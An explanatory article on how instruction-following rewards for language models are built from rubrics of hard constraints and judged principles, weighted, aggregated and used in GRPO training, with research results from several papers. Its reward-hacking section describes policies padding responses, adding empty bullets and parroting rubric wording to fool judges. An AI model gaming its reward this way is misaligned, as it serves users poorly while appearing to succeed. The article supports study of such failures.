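# Hard constraints and quality principles in instruction-following rewards, and what their weights do to training

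## How an instruction is turned into a reward

Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning in post-training, the late stage that turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. The model being trained, which researchers call the policy, writes responses to a prompt. Each response gets a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it produces more responses like those with high rewards.

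A single request usually mixes requirements that anyone can check by counting with qualities that somebody has to judge. The hard part is combining them into the one number that the training algorithm needs. If the countable requirements make up most of that number, training can produce a policy that meets them but writes badly.

Suppose a landlord asks a language model to write a notice telling tenants that the water will be shut off on Tuesday at 9 a.m. and back on by 3 p.m. The landlord sets three conditions: the notice must be under 120 words, have exactly three bullet points, and not mention the contractor. A good notice should also tell tenants what they need to know, be courteous, and add nothing needless.

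### Criteria, verifiers and judges

Each of those six demands is a criterion, one thing to score a response against. The word limit, the bullet count and the ban on the contractor are hard constraints, because a notice either meets them or fails them. The other three are principles, which a notice can meet to different degrees, and two sensible readers might disagree about how courteous a notice is.

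The list of criteria for a prompt is its rubric, which usually gives each criterion a numerical weight that sets how much it counts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria covering several dimensions of performance, and stresses that it is written in ordinary language and shares its vagueness. For example, the criterion "Add nothing needless" doesn't specify whose needs count.

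A short program, called a verifier, can check the rubric's word limit by counting the words and returning a pass or a fail. No comparable program can check whether a notice is courteous, so developers use a judge, a language model that reads the prompt, the response and the criterion and returns a score. The judge is normally a separate model from the policy, and its scores are subjective even when they are written as decimals.

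### How lists of criteria replaced a single score

Rewards for language models were learned from human preferences before they were written as lists of criteria. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, has three steps, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). First, developers train a model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts which response people would prefer. Finally, they optimise the policy, the language model being trained, against the reward model's ratings.

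A reward model could score the landlord's notice, but it would return only one number, and nobody could tell from a 0.7 whether the notice was too long or too curt. A worse problem, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is that reward models tend to reward superficial features of the preferred responses, such as length and formatting quirks, and need large numbers of human comparisons to train. If the people who compared notices happened to like long ones, the model would reward length, whatever this landlord asked for.

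Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early method for training on written criteria. A language model picks the better of two responses according to a written principle, and its choices are used in place of human preferences. As Lambert describes the method, training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF, so the policy still gets a single preference-based score.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier that checks the response. The policy earns a reward if the response passes and nothing if it fails. This suits mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with the known one or run the code against tests. It also suits the landlord's word limit, but RLVR can't reward courtesy on its own. Researchers who reward a policy for meeting constraints like the word limit call the method IF-RLVR, for instruction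 following.

Rubrics were an attempt to approximate verification for prompts that have no checkable answer. Lambert dates their spread in training to late 2024 and 2025, and suggests that they began to work as judge models improved. He reprints a rubric for a prompt about a museum exhibit. Its ten criteria range from the number of artifacts to the consistency of the style, and each is tagged as a "Hard Rule" or a "Principle". Developers generally create a new rubric for every training prompt. Because this gets expensive, they often start from a general rubric for the subject area and have a language model fill in the details.

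The practice seems to have reached large commercial models. Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the systems whose technical reports describe rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation. They add that the documentation is often partial, so outsiders know much less about the rubrics and weights in these systems than about those in academic experiments.

### Adding up the scores

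Six scores are still not a reward. The rule that turns them into one number is the aggregation, and the standard choice is a weighted average:

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

Here s_k is the score on criterion k, from 0 to 1, and w_k is that criterion's weight. A hard constraint scores either 0 or 1, while a principle can score anywhere in that range. If no weight is negative, dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues note that this division also makes rewards comparable across prompts with different numbers of criteria, and that RLVR is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1.

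To see the formula at work, give each of the landlord's hard constraints a weight of 2 and each principle a weight of 1. (These weights are only for illustration.) Now suppose the policy writes this:

> Dear tenants,
>
> We are very sorry, but the building's water will be off on Tuesday from 9 a.m. Please fill a kettle and a jug or two before then. Thank you all for your patience.

The notice has 51 words and three bullets, and it leaves out the contractor. It is polite, but it contains two apologies and no information about when the water will come back. A judge might score it as follows.

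| Criterion | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 120 words | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Exactly three bullet points | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| No mention of the contractor | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tells tenants what they need to know | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Courteous | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nothing needless | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 9 | | 8.0 |

The reward is 8/9, or about 0.89, which is high for a notice that doesn't tell people what time the water will be back on. Leaving out the hour lowers the score by only 0.6 of a point out of 9. Because the notice meets the three hard constraints, its reward would have been 0.67 even if the judge had given zero for everything else.

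Researchers use much the same arithmetic to test finished models. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the benchmark. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or false content, and a response's score is its total points divided by the most it could have earned on the positive criteria.

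### From rewards to a training update

The algorithm needs a baseline to compare the reward of 0.89 against. If the policy usually scores 0.95 on this prompt, the notice above is worse than usual, and if it usually scores 0.5, the notice is much better than usual.

Older methods get one by training an additional network, the value function, to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came out of the AI company DeepSeek, does without that network, and so saves the memory it would take up. It has the policy answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers with one another. The procedure runs like this:

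1. Sample a group of responses to one prompt from the current policy. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 per prompt; four are enough to show the idea.
2. Score each response and aggregate its scores into a reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.
5. Adjust the policy so that responses with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

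The result of step 4 is the advantage. For response i in a group of G responses,

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

Suppose the policy writes four notices for the landlord. Notice A is the one above. Notice B is clear, courteous and spare, with full marks on all three principles, but it names the plumbing firm. Notice C rambles for 150 words and five bullets without naming the firm, and its scores on the principles add up to 2. Notice D meets every constraint and gets full marks on the principles.

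| Notice | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: omits when the water returns | 0.89 | +0.11 | +0.53 |
| B: names the contractor | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| C: too long, five bullets | 0.44 | −0.33 | −1.60 |
| D: meets every criterion | 1.00 | +0.22 | +1.07 |

The mean reward is 0.78 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, dividing by the number of responses in the group as in the formula from *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training models to reason. The update pushes the policy towards D, away from C and, less strongly, towards A. B has exactly the average reward, so it has no effect. It is very debatable whether A deserves encouragement and B doesn't, since B, unlike A, tells tenants when they'll have water. With equal weights on all six criteria, the two would have tied at 0.83.

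GRPO gives every token (a word or a piece of a word) in a response the same advantage, so it reinforces the useful "9 a.m." in notice A as much as the second apology. The algorithm has no information about which sentence raised the reward. Training therefore depends on large numbers of comparisons, in which useful sentences appear more often in the better notices.

The adjustment in step 5 also needs limits, because four notices are thin evidence for a large change. In the form that Lambert gives, the algorithm maximises

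J = (1/G) Σ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β · KL

The ratio ρ_i is the probability of response i under the updated policy divided by its probability under the version that generated it. It starts at 1, and raising it for notice D increases J. The clip function stops that gain at 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a typical value, making D more than 20 per cent more likely brings no further gain from this batch. (Implementations usually apply the limit token by token.) The last term is a penalty, with strength β, on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model.

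A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation because, when the rewards in a group barely differ, dividing by a small standard deviation turns small gaps into large advantages. But Lambert thinks this change can reduce what the policy learns from difficult prompts on which only one or two responses succeed.

### Reward hacking

This training raises the measured reward, but it improves the notices only to the extent that the reward reflects what the landlord and the tenants wanted. In reward hacking, the policy raises its reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, or while damaging it. This does not require any intention to cheat, because if notices with a feature that adds nothing useful score above the group mean, GRPO makes that feature more common.

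A policy can exploit a hard constraint in an obvious way, since a bullet point that contains only the word "Thanks" still counts as a bullet point. It can also exploit principles, because the judge works from a short phrase. Shan and Shao sort the resulting failures into three kinds. The first is verbosity, where the policy pads a response so that it seems complete. The second is what they call criterion bleeding, where one quality improves at the expense of another. For example, a notice that reads "No water Tuesday" is concise but not very useful. The third is parroting the rubric, as when a notice assures tenants that it "contains all the information you need" and the judge accepts the claim.

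Shan and Shao acknowledge that the evidence for these claims is uneven. They consider it established that optimizing hard for an imperfect reward eventually damages the quality it stands for, but they present their account of hacking through the wording of rubrics as a synthesis of the literature. Lambert describes how the established problem usually develops in RLHF. The reward model's score keeps rising through training, but quality, measured by human judgement or by tests kept out of training, starts to fall at some point, so a developer who watches only the reward will miss the decline.

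## Telling hard constraints from principles

Many criteria don't divide into hard constraints and principles as easily as the landlord's seemed to. A researcher who calls a criterion "hard" may mean that the user stated it, that a program can check it, that a response can only pass or fail it, or that nothing else in the response makes up for failing it. A criterion can have some of these properties without the others.

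### Four distinctions

A criterion is stated if the request contains it, and implied if a reader has to infer it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents. The request doesn't forbid jargon, but a response full of it fails. Similarly, a request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes.

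A criterion is checkable by program if a fixed procedure run on the response text can determine whether the response meets it. Otherwise, a person or a model has to judge.

A rubric's author has some choice over whether a criterion is pass-or-fail or graded. For example, a judge can give a yes or a no on courtesy, and a program can give partial credit to a notice that runs ten words over its limit. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark that tests research agents on everyday and professional questions, makes all 4,014 of its criteria pass-or-fail, even those about how thoroughly a recommendation compares the options. *LH-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long office tasks, uses a scale from 1 to 5 but ties the levels to events that anyone can check in the record of the agent's work, such as whether it created one file before another. Agreement between judges, measured by kappa, which corrects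 for chance, was 0.15 higher than with an earlier rubric whose vague levels ran from "Inadequate" to "Expert". The clearer levels may not explain the whole increase, because experts had also replaced a language model as the rubric's author and cut the number of criteria from eight to four.

Finally, a criterion is non-negotiable if the person who made the request would refuse any response that failed it, however good the rest was. Otherwise, high scores on other criteria can make up for failing it. The weighted average treats every criterion this way, so Notice B still earned 0.78 after naming the plumbing firm against the landlord's instructions. Calling the ban "hard" doesn't change the calculation. A developer who wants to enforce it needs a different aggregation rule, such as a gate that withholds the reward when a response violates the ban.

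The table shows how freely the four properties combine. The last column is a guess about what a typical user would want.

| Criterion | Origin | Checked by | Score | Open to trade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not sound condescending | Stated | Judgement | Graded | A little |
| Reply in the user's language | Usually implied | Program | Met or failed | Rarely |
| Write about 300 words | Stated | Program | Graded | Yes |
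| Use three bullet points if possible | Stated | Program | Met or failed | Yes |
| Avoid jargon, for grandparents | Implied | Judgement | Graded | Somewhat |
| Refuse a dangerous request | Implied | Judgement | Met or failed | No |

A "hard" constraint can mean one that is explicitly stated or one that a program can check, and some requirements meet only one of these definitions. "Do not sound condescending" is as explicit as any word limit, but a program could only look for particular phrases, and a response can be condescending without any of them. Hardly anyone asks for a reply in their own language, yet language-identification software can easily check for this, with an exception for people who want a translation.

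People often deliberately link how objective a criterion is to how much it matters. The guidelines for *LifeSearch* favour objective criteria and reserve unavoidable subjective preferences for optional aspects of a task. This is sensible in a benchmark, where the ranking of agents shouldn't depend on a judge's taste. It would be a poor rule for deciding what matters to a user, because someone who asks not to be talked down to is making a subjective request and may care about little else. Gunjal and colleagues assign importance separately, using numbers or labels such as Essential and Optional, so a criterion that needs judgement can still count for a lot.

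### Three ways to ask for concision

A developer gives something up by moving a criterion from one type to another. For example, a developer can include concision in the reward as a principle, a word limit or a penalty.

As a principle, concision means saying what the reader needs and stopping. Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K2, uses a version of this in training, under which a response should be succinct while fully addressing what the user wants. This keeps the purpose of concision but makes judgments less predictable. One judge will treat "Thank you all for your patience" as courtesy and another as padding. Judges can also err consistently in one direction. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs of responses in which the worse one was often longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini picked the better response only 40 per cent of the time, which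 is worse than chance.

The right amount of detail also depends on the setting. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a customer service chatbot may need to be brief where a research assistant needs to be thorough, so the same two responses should earn different rewards in each. "Be concise" doesn't specify which setting the judge is scoring.

A 120-word limit avoids disagreement because anyone can count the words, but it doesn't measure whether the words are needed. It passes a 119-word notice that is half filler and fails a 121-word notice in which tenants need every word. Once a notice is within the limit, cutting further doesn't increase the policy's reward.

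The third form is a penalty, which subtracts from the reward when a response contains too much. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), an automated loop revises the guidance for writing rubrics that grade sections of research papers. The loop's input lists each candidate's length penalty alongside its weighted rubric score, and its instructions mention a rubric that keeps rewarding "fluent over-inclusion", meaning well-written but unnecessary material. Moonshot combines a penalty with a limit by giving each response a token budget that depends on the type of task, then truncating and penalising any response that exceeds it. Moonshot reports that this made responses much more token-efficient.

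A length penalty keeps up the pressure to cut, but it applies equally to padding and useful content. Suppose each word lowers the reward by 0.01. The notice that omitted the hour when the water returns could add "It should be back by 3 p.m." This would raise its score for telling tenants what they need from 0.4 to 1, adding 0.6/9, or about 0.067, to the reward. But the seven extra words would subtract 0.07, so the policy gets a slightly higher reward by omitting the time. A developer can avoid this by penalising only padding, but then a judge has to decide what counts as padding, which brings back the vagueness of the principle.

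### Hard rules and principles from ranked responses

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known attempt to produce both kinds of criteria at scale. It is a dataset of prompts and rubrics in which every criterion is labelled either a hard rule or a principle. The paper defines a hard rule as a requirement stated explicitly in the user's prompt, and a principle as a broader, implied quality such as sound reasoning, factual accuracy or a coherent style.

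The method starts from prompts that already have two or more responses ranked by preference. For the instruction-following data, the preferred response passes every verifier and the rejected one doesn't. For the science and medical data, a group of existing reward models ranks responses from several language models.

A language model (GPT-4.1-Mini) then reads each prompt and its ranked responses and writes a rubric. The model is told to list the explicit requirements as hard rules, look for what makes the better responses better, and restate each difference as a general principle. For example, if the preferred notice told tenants to fill a kettle, the principle might be that a response should help its readers prepare. Liu and colleagues call this contrastive rubric generation. They argue that hard rules are easy to extract from the prompt alone, while principles are subtle and easier to identify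 by comparing a good response with a bad one.

The instructions also forbid criteria that mention specific names, facts or numbers from the topic. This keeps the principles general, but it would rule out the criterion "says that the water returns by 3 p.m.", which is probably what the tenants care about most. The sample rubrics don't always follow this rule, and one names direct air carbon capture.

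The next step filters the rubrics. A language model compares the responses again, this time with the rubric in front of it, and the rubric survives if

(pairs judged in agreement with the preference labels) / (all pairs) ≥ 0.5

The judge must get the single pair right for a prompt with two responses, and at least three of the six pairs right for a prompt with four. Liu and colleagues then discard the pairs the judge got wrong and keep the rest as training data.

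A threshold of 0.5 is lenient. A judge that ignored the rubric and guessed at random on each of six pairs would get at least three right about 66 per cent of the time. The filter also scores the rubric as a whole, so a rubric with one useful word limit and seven useless principles can pass. For the science and medical prompts, agreement with the labels means agreement with other reward models, so the rubrics may inherit those models' biases.

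Liu and colleagues used the surviving data to fine-tune two small models, one to write rubrics and the other to choose between two responses using a rubric. The pair, which they call Rubric-RM, has an average score across their reward-model benchmarks that compares well with other systems' scores.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B writing rubrics and judging, without fine-tuning | 57.7 |
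| Best competing reward model of about the same size | 61.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judging without a rubric | 64.9 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 70.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judging with rubrics from GPT-4.1-Mini | 71.3 |
| Rubric-RM-8B, majority of five verdicts | 73.0 |

The two Gemini rows suggest that a rubric helps a judge that hasn't been trained to use one. Nearly half of that gain comes from one test of precise instruction following, where the score rose from 13.2 to 42.5. Fine-tuning on the filtered data accounts for the increase from 57.7 to 70.1.

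None of this shows that dividing hard rules from principles helps. Liu and colleagues report no ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes, to test the division. They could have kept every criterion and deleted the labels, or trained on hard rules alone. They argue for combining the two from individual cases, such as a prompt that asks for a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two competing reward models ranked a longer response higher, while Rubric-RM rejected it for breaking the paragraph limit.

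The labels overlap in the same case. The rubric lists "strong imagery and creative language" as a hard rule, because the user asked for it, and "sensory-rich language" as a principle, though the two are hard to tell apart. In the rubric on carbon capture, a concise summary of the source is a hard rule and concise language is a principle. Liu and colleagues seem to have encountered this problem, because their instructions to the judge don't rely on the labels. Instead, the judge has to find the single most important objective criterion, such as a word limit or a required format, which they call the "gatekeeper". Requests to be creative or to write clearly can't be gatekeepers, even if the user made them. The method therefore sorts criteria by origin when it writes the rubric and by whether they can be checked objectively when it applies the rubric, and any benefit could come from either step.

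### Sorting by subject or by purpose

Yu and colleagues use "principle" more broadly, for any written instruction about which responses a reward model should prefer. They wrote 200 principles and sorted them by subject matter into content, structure, tone, logic and style. These categories cut across all four distinctions. Structure, for instance, could include both "use exactly three bullet points" and "present the information in a clear order", and only a judge can assess the second.

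A single instruction can also set priorities among several criteria, which is more useful. The hard cases in the RM-Bench benchmark pair a correct, plain response with a wrong but detailed one. Yu and colleagues tested their trained reward model and the model they had started from on this benchmark, instructing both to put factual accuracy above presentation and length. The trained model got 84.4 per cent of the hard cases right, and the starting model got 74.4 per cent. They also found that instructions with clear priorities and structured rules generally worked better than vaguer ones. Writing priorities into an instruction is a way to express the fourth distinction, what may be traded for what, in ordinary language.

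In an ablation, removing the instructions from both training and testing lowered accuracy on the paper's own benchmark from 81.9 to 67.4 per cent. But the right answer on that benchmark depends on the instruction, so a model without it lacks information it needs to answer correctly. The result shows that a reward model can use written priorities, but it gives little evidence about whether the five categories are good ones.

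Moonshot sorts Kimi K2's criteria by purpose. Core rubrics describe the general character the company wants: clear and relevant answers, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Prescriptive rubrics block particular kinds of reward hacking. Moonshot's data team writes a further set for specific kinds of instruction. During training, Kimi K2 judges its own responses by comparing them in pairs against a combination of these rubrics.

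Under the two prescriptive rubrics, a response must not open with a compliment to the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good response. The developer added these rules, which are neither stated in the user's request nor really implied by it. They look like hard constraints because a response either breaks them or doesn't, but recognising a compliment takes some judgement.

Moonshot can also mark a rubric as mandatory, but the judge model may still weigh it against its own prior preferences, so a mandatory rubric is not strictly binding. Moonshot says it allows this so that the judgements can adapt as the model changes. However, an outsider who reads the rubric can't tell how much a mandatory item will count.

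Strict rules also have drawbacks. Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident answers even when the matter is uncertain, because they discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation. A ban on hedging removes a lot of filler, but it also removes hedges from answers that need them.

### How model-written rubrics differ from human ones

To measure how well language models write rubrics, Zhang and colleagues assembled 1,147 pairs of responses and had experts write a rubric for each prompt. The experts saw only the prompt, so the responses couldn't influence them. Each rubric had two to ten yes-or-no criteria, covering both stated and implied requirements. Language models then picked the better response in each pair with no rubric, with their own rubric, and with the experts' rubric. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four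 of the seven judges.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

All seven judges scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubric than with their own. People also did worse with poorer rubrics. On a sample of 100 pairs, human evaluators were right 92 per cent of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61 per cent with rubrics from Gemini. The benchmark deliberately includes pairs that mislead judges, so the gap could well be smaller on ordinary training prompts.

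The models' main weakness was finding implied requirements. When Zhang and colleagues had models write rubrics by the OpenRubrics method, the rubrics averaged 15.4 criteria per prompt but recovered only 47.5 per cent of the experts' criteria. Of the models' criteria, 72.6 per cent matched nothing on the experts' list. Zhang and colleagues call this the hallucination rate, which is a bit harsh, because sensible criteria that the experts left out count as hallucinations too. The models also worked from a prompt, without the fine-tuning that Rubric-RM received.

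Zhang and colleagues also rated individual criteria from 1 to 5 on rigidity (how strictly the criterion applies) and necessity (how essential it is to the request). Of the model-written criteria, 13.7 per cent were high in rigidity but low in necessity, compared with 8.4 per cent of those written by human experts. Rigidity and necessity were only weakly correlated in the experts' criteria (0.31) and barely correlated in the models' (0.13).

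In one example, a user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB in all cases, which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the response to admit this and define the subset it would handle. The model's rubric required particular software libraries that the user had never mentioned. It also treated "all cases" as a hard constraint, which was a mistake even though the user had stated it. The model's rubric therefore favoured a response that falsely claimed to be complete over one that was honest about its limits.

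Models can also write rules that are too lenient. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared rubrics on 200 training examples and found the human-revised one generally stricter than those from three language models. People had mostly tightened criteria that were too permissive or too vague. Both findings make sense if models are often strict about the wrong things, but the difference may also come from the subject, since people want firm rules for safety.

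A judge can misapply even a good rubric by treating a hard constraint as something other criteria can outweigh. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, the human rubric required a complete, ready-to-use piece of code. The judge identified that one response didn't provide it, but still chose that response for its better explanation. In another case, both responses failed a requirement to name a real NFL quarterback, and the judge just counted how many criteria each had met. The rubrics were plain checklists that didn't mark which items were binding, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding such a mark.

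### Classifying a criterion

Since the four properties vary independently, the safest course is to settle each one with its own question:

1. Does the criterion ask for one thing? If it asks for several, split it, because the parts may belong to different types.
2. Where does it come from: the request, an inference from the request, or the developer?
3. Can a program settle it from the text? If so, write down the test and try to think of a response that passes the test but defeats the purpose.
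4. Is a near miss worth anything? If it is, grade the criterion. If it isn't, make it pass-or-fail.
5. Would the person who asked accept a response that failed this criterion but was excellent otherwise? If not, the criterion is non-negotiable.

The last answer shouldn't follow automatically from the others. For the tenants' notice, the questions give this:

| Criterion | Origin | Checked by | Score | Open to trade? |
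|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 120 words | Stated | Program | Met or failed | Unclear |
| Exactly three bullet points | Stated | Program | Met or failed | Probably |
| No mention of the contractor | Stated | Program and judgement | Met or failed | No |
| Gives the day and both times | Stated | Mostly program | Met or failed | No |
| Tells tenants anything else they need | Implied | Judgement | Graded | Yes |
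| Courteous | Implied | Judgement | Graded | Within reason |
| Nothing needless | Implied | Judgement | Graded | Yes |

The fourth row is new. The original rubric covered the times only under a general principle about telling tenants what they need to know, which had a weight of 1. The times now have their own criterion because the landlord included them in the request, a program can look for them (allowing for variants such as "15:00"), and a notice about a water shut-off is not much use without them. Notice A, which earned 0.89, fails this criterion.

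A program can't fully check the ban on mentioning the contractor. Searching for the firm's name would catch Notice B, which used it, but would miss a description such as "the plumber from the shop on the corner".

It is unclear from the request whether the word limit can be exceeded for the sake of a better notice. If the notice has to fit a frame in the lobby, 125 words may be too many, but if the landlord only meant "keep it short", 125 words would do. A model could ask in conversation, but in training there is usually no landlord to ask, so the author of the rubric has to guess how strict the limit is. The author should record that guess separately from the fact that a program can count the words.

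## How each kind of criterion is checked

During training, the system has to score every response in every group on each of the rubric's criteria, usually without anyone reading the results. It can score a criterion with a program, with a judge, or with a language model that finds a value and a program that checks it.

### A program, an extractor or a judge

A program can fully check the landlord's word limit. Developers often have a language model write such programs, which works well for simple constraints. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked their model-written programs by hand and found almost no errors.

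Other criteria require a fact that a program could check once it has been found in the text. A notice might give the time the water returns as "3 p.m.", "15:00" or "three in the afternoon". A language model called an extractor reads the notice and copies out the time, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extractor doesn't decide whether the notice passes. If the notice gives no time, the extractor should return an empty value.

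Courtesy has no value to extract, so it goes to a judge.

| Route | Suits | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | Word limits, keywords, formats | Passes text that meets the test but defeats its purpose |
| Extractor, then program | Times, names, numbers | The extractor supplies a value that the response never gave |
| Judge | Tone, style, relevance | Miscounts, gives different scores on different readings, or favours a feature that adds nothing |

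Peng and colleagues measured how much the choice of checker matters. They used pairs of responses in which the worse one broke either only hard constraints or only "soft" constraints, their term for requirements that take judgement, such as style. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each checker identified the better response.

| Checker | Hard constraints | Soft constraints |
|---|---|---|
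| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 |
| Judge only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5 | 48.1 |
| Judge only (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) | 19.7 | 45.3 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 |

Many of these figures are below 50 per cent, presumably because a checker that gives both responses the same score gets no credit. The judges did particularly badly on length and keywords, since language models are poor at counting. Even the combined checker was right on only 58.1 per cent of all pairs.

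### VerIF: code for hard constraints, a reasoning model for soft ones

Peng and colleagues built a training method, VerIF, on this division. Code checks the hard constraints (length, format and keywords) and returns 1 if the response meets all of them and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, judges all the soft constraints at once and returns 1 or 0 in the same way. The reward is the average of these two numbers, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

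Under this rule, two of the landlord's notices would each get 0.5. Notice A meets the hard constraints but omits the hour when the water returns, and Notice B is excellent but names the contractor. A notice that breaks one hard constraint also gets no more credit than one that breaks all three.

The training data has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. A language model wrote most of the constraints by listing requirements that an existing response already met, which avoids impossible combinations. About 78 per cent of the constraints are soft, so the code checks less than a quarter of them, but it determines half of the reward.

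Peng and colleagues then trained the same starting model with different parts of the checker removed. IFEval tests constraints such as length and format, Multi-IF extends this to several turns and languages, and CFBench covers a wider range of constraints.

| Reward used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| VerIF | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
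| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for soft constraints, hard ones ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

The policy trained on code alone did worst on all three tests, and on CFBench it fell four points below the model it started from. This may be partly because its reward left out most of the constraints in the data. Leaving out the hard constraints instead raised the CFBench score by a point, which could be chance, although Peng and colleagues say that removing any component hurts performance.

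Using the judge to score everything worked surprisingly close to as well as the full method, given how poorly the judge had done on hard constraints in the paired test. The judge's reward also rose faster during training. Peng and colleagues suggest that a judge may be easier to fit or hack than code.

Replacing the judge, QwQ-32B, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that doesn't reason at length, lowered the trained model's IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.9. But QwQ-32B is slow. Even with eight GPUs running it, computing rewards took about 80 per cent of each training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts needed only one GPU, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

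### Checklists written from failures

VerIF checks each constraint with either code or a judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses both to score the same item where possible.

Four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters first responded to each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then read the responses, listed the ways a response could fail, and wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions to catch those failures, giving each question an importance score from 0 to 100. For comparison, the same model also wrote checklists from the instructions alone. On FollowBench, a test with up to five levels of constraints, the policy trained on the instruction-only checklists met every constraint on 72.8 per cent of prompts, compared with 75.3 per cent for the policy trained on checklists written from failures.

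In early experiments, policies sometimes learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added one item to every checklist, with an importance of 100. It covers whether the response addresses the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone.

Checking an item takes up to four steps:

1. The judge, again Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores the response on the item from 0 to 100.
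2. It does this 25 times, and the system takes the mean, because single scores vary.
3. If there is a program for the item, its verdict becomes a 0 or a 100, and the system averages it with the judge's score.
4. The system combines the items into a weighted average, using the importance scores as weights.

The model that writes the programs has instructions to produce one only if it is certain that the test is exact.

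Viswanathan and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt, kept the 40 per cent of pairs that differed most on some item, and trained the policy on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than using the scores in GRPO. DPO makes the higher-scoring response in each pair more likely relative to the other. It uses only the order of the two scores, so small errors in checking often make no difference.

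The table compares the results with those from two other ways of choosing the better response. The IFEval column uses the strict score, as in the VerIF table.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
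| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

The same judge hurt performance when used without a checklist and improved it when used with one, which is strong evidence that breaking the question into items helps. Viswanathan and colleagues stress that their method was the only one to improve results on every benchmark, although the gain on strict IFEval is only a tenth of a point. The policy trained with the reward model did much better than the checklist policy on AlpacaEval, which uses general requests, but worse on the three benchmarks that test precise constraints (IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench).

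### Hiding the answer from the extractor

Extractors are most useful when a task has definite answers along with other qualities worth rewarding. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLR³, a system of this kind developed at Huawei for questions about images.

In RLR³, a criterion can carry a verifier tag, which names the program that will check it. The programs handle text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and boxes or points in an image. A tagged criterion goes first to a language model acting as the extractor, then to the named program. The same model judges untagged criteria, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1.

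The extractor must return a value taken from the response. Otherwise, a rubric could ask it to return "true" if the response describes the scene correctly, and the program would only confirm that "true" equals "true". That would present a judge's opinion as an exact check, so the rules for writing rubrics forbid it.

The extractor also never receives the correct answer, because it might copy that answer instead of finding the one in the response. Neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image, because a model that has it might work out the answer itself and attribute it to the response.

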